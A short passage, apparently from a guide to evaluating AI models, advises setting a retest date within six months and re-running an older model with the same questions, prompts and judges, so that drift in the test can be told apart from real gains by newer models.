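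Finally, the evaluator should include a retest date with the results. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra equals three or four months of progress. It is reasonable to retest within six months, or sooner if a major new model appears. The retest should include one of the old models, with the same questions, prompts and judges. If the old model's score has changed by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed, and this may account for part of the newer models' gains.
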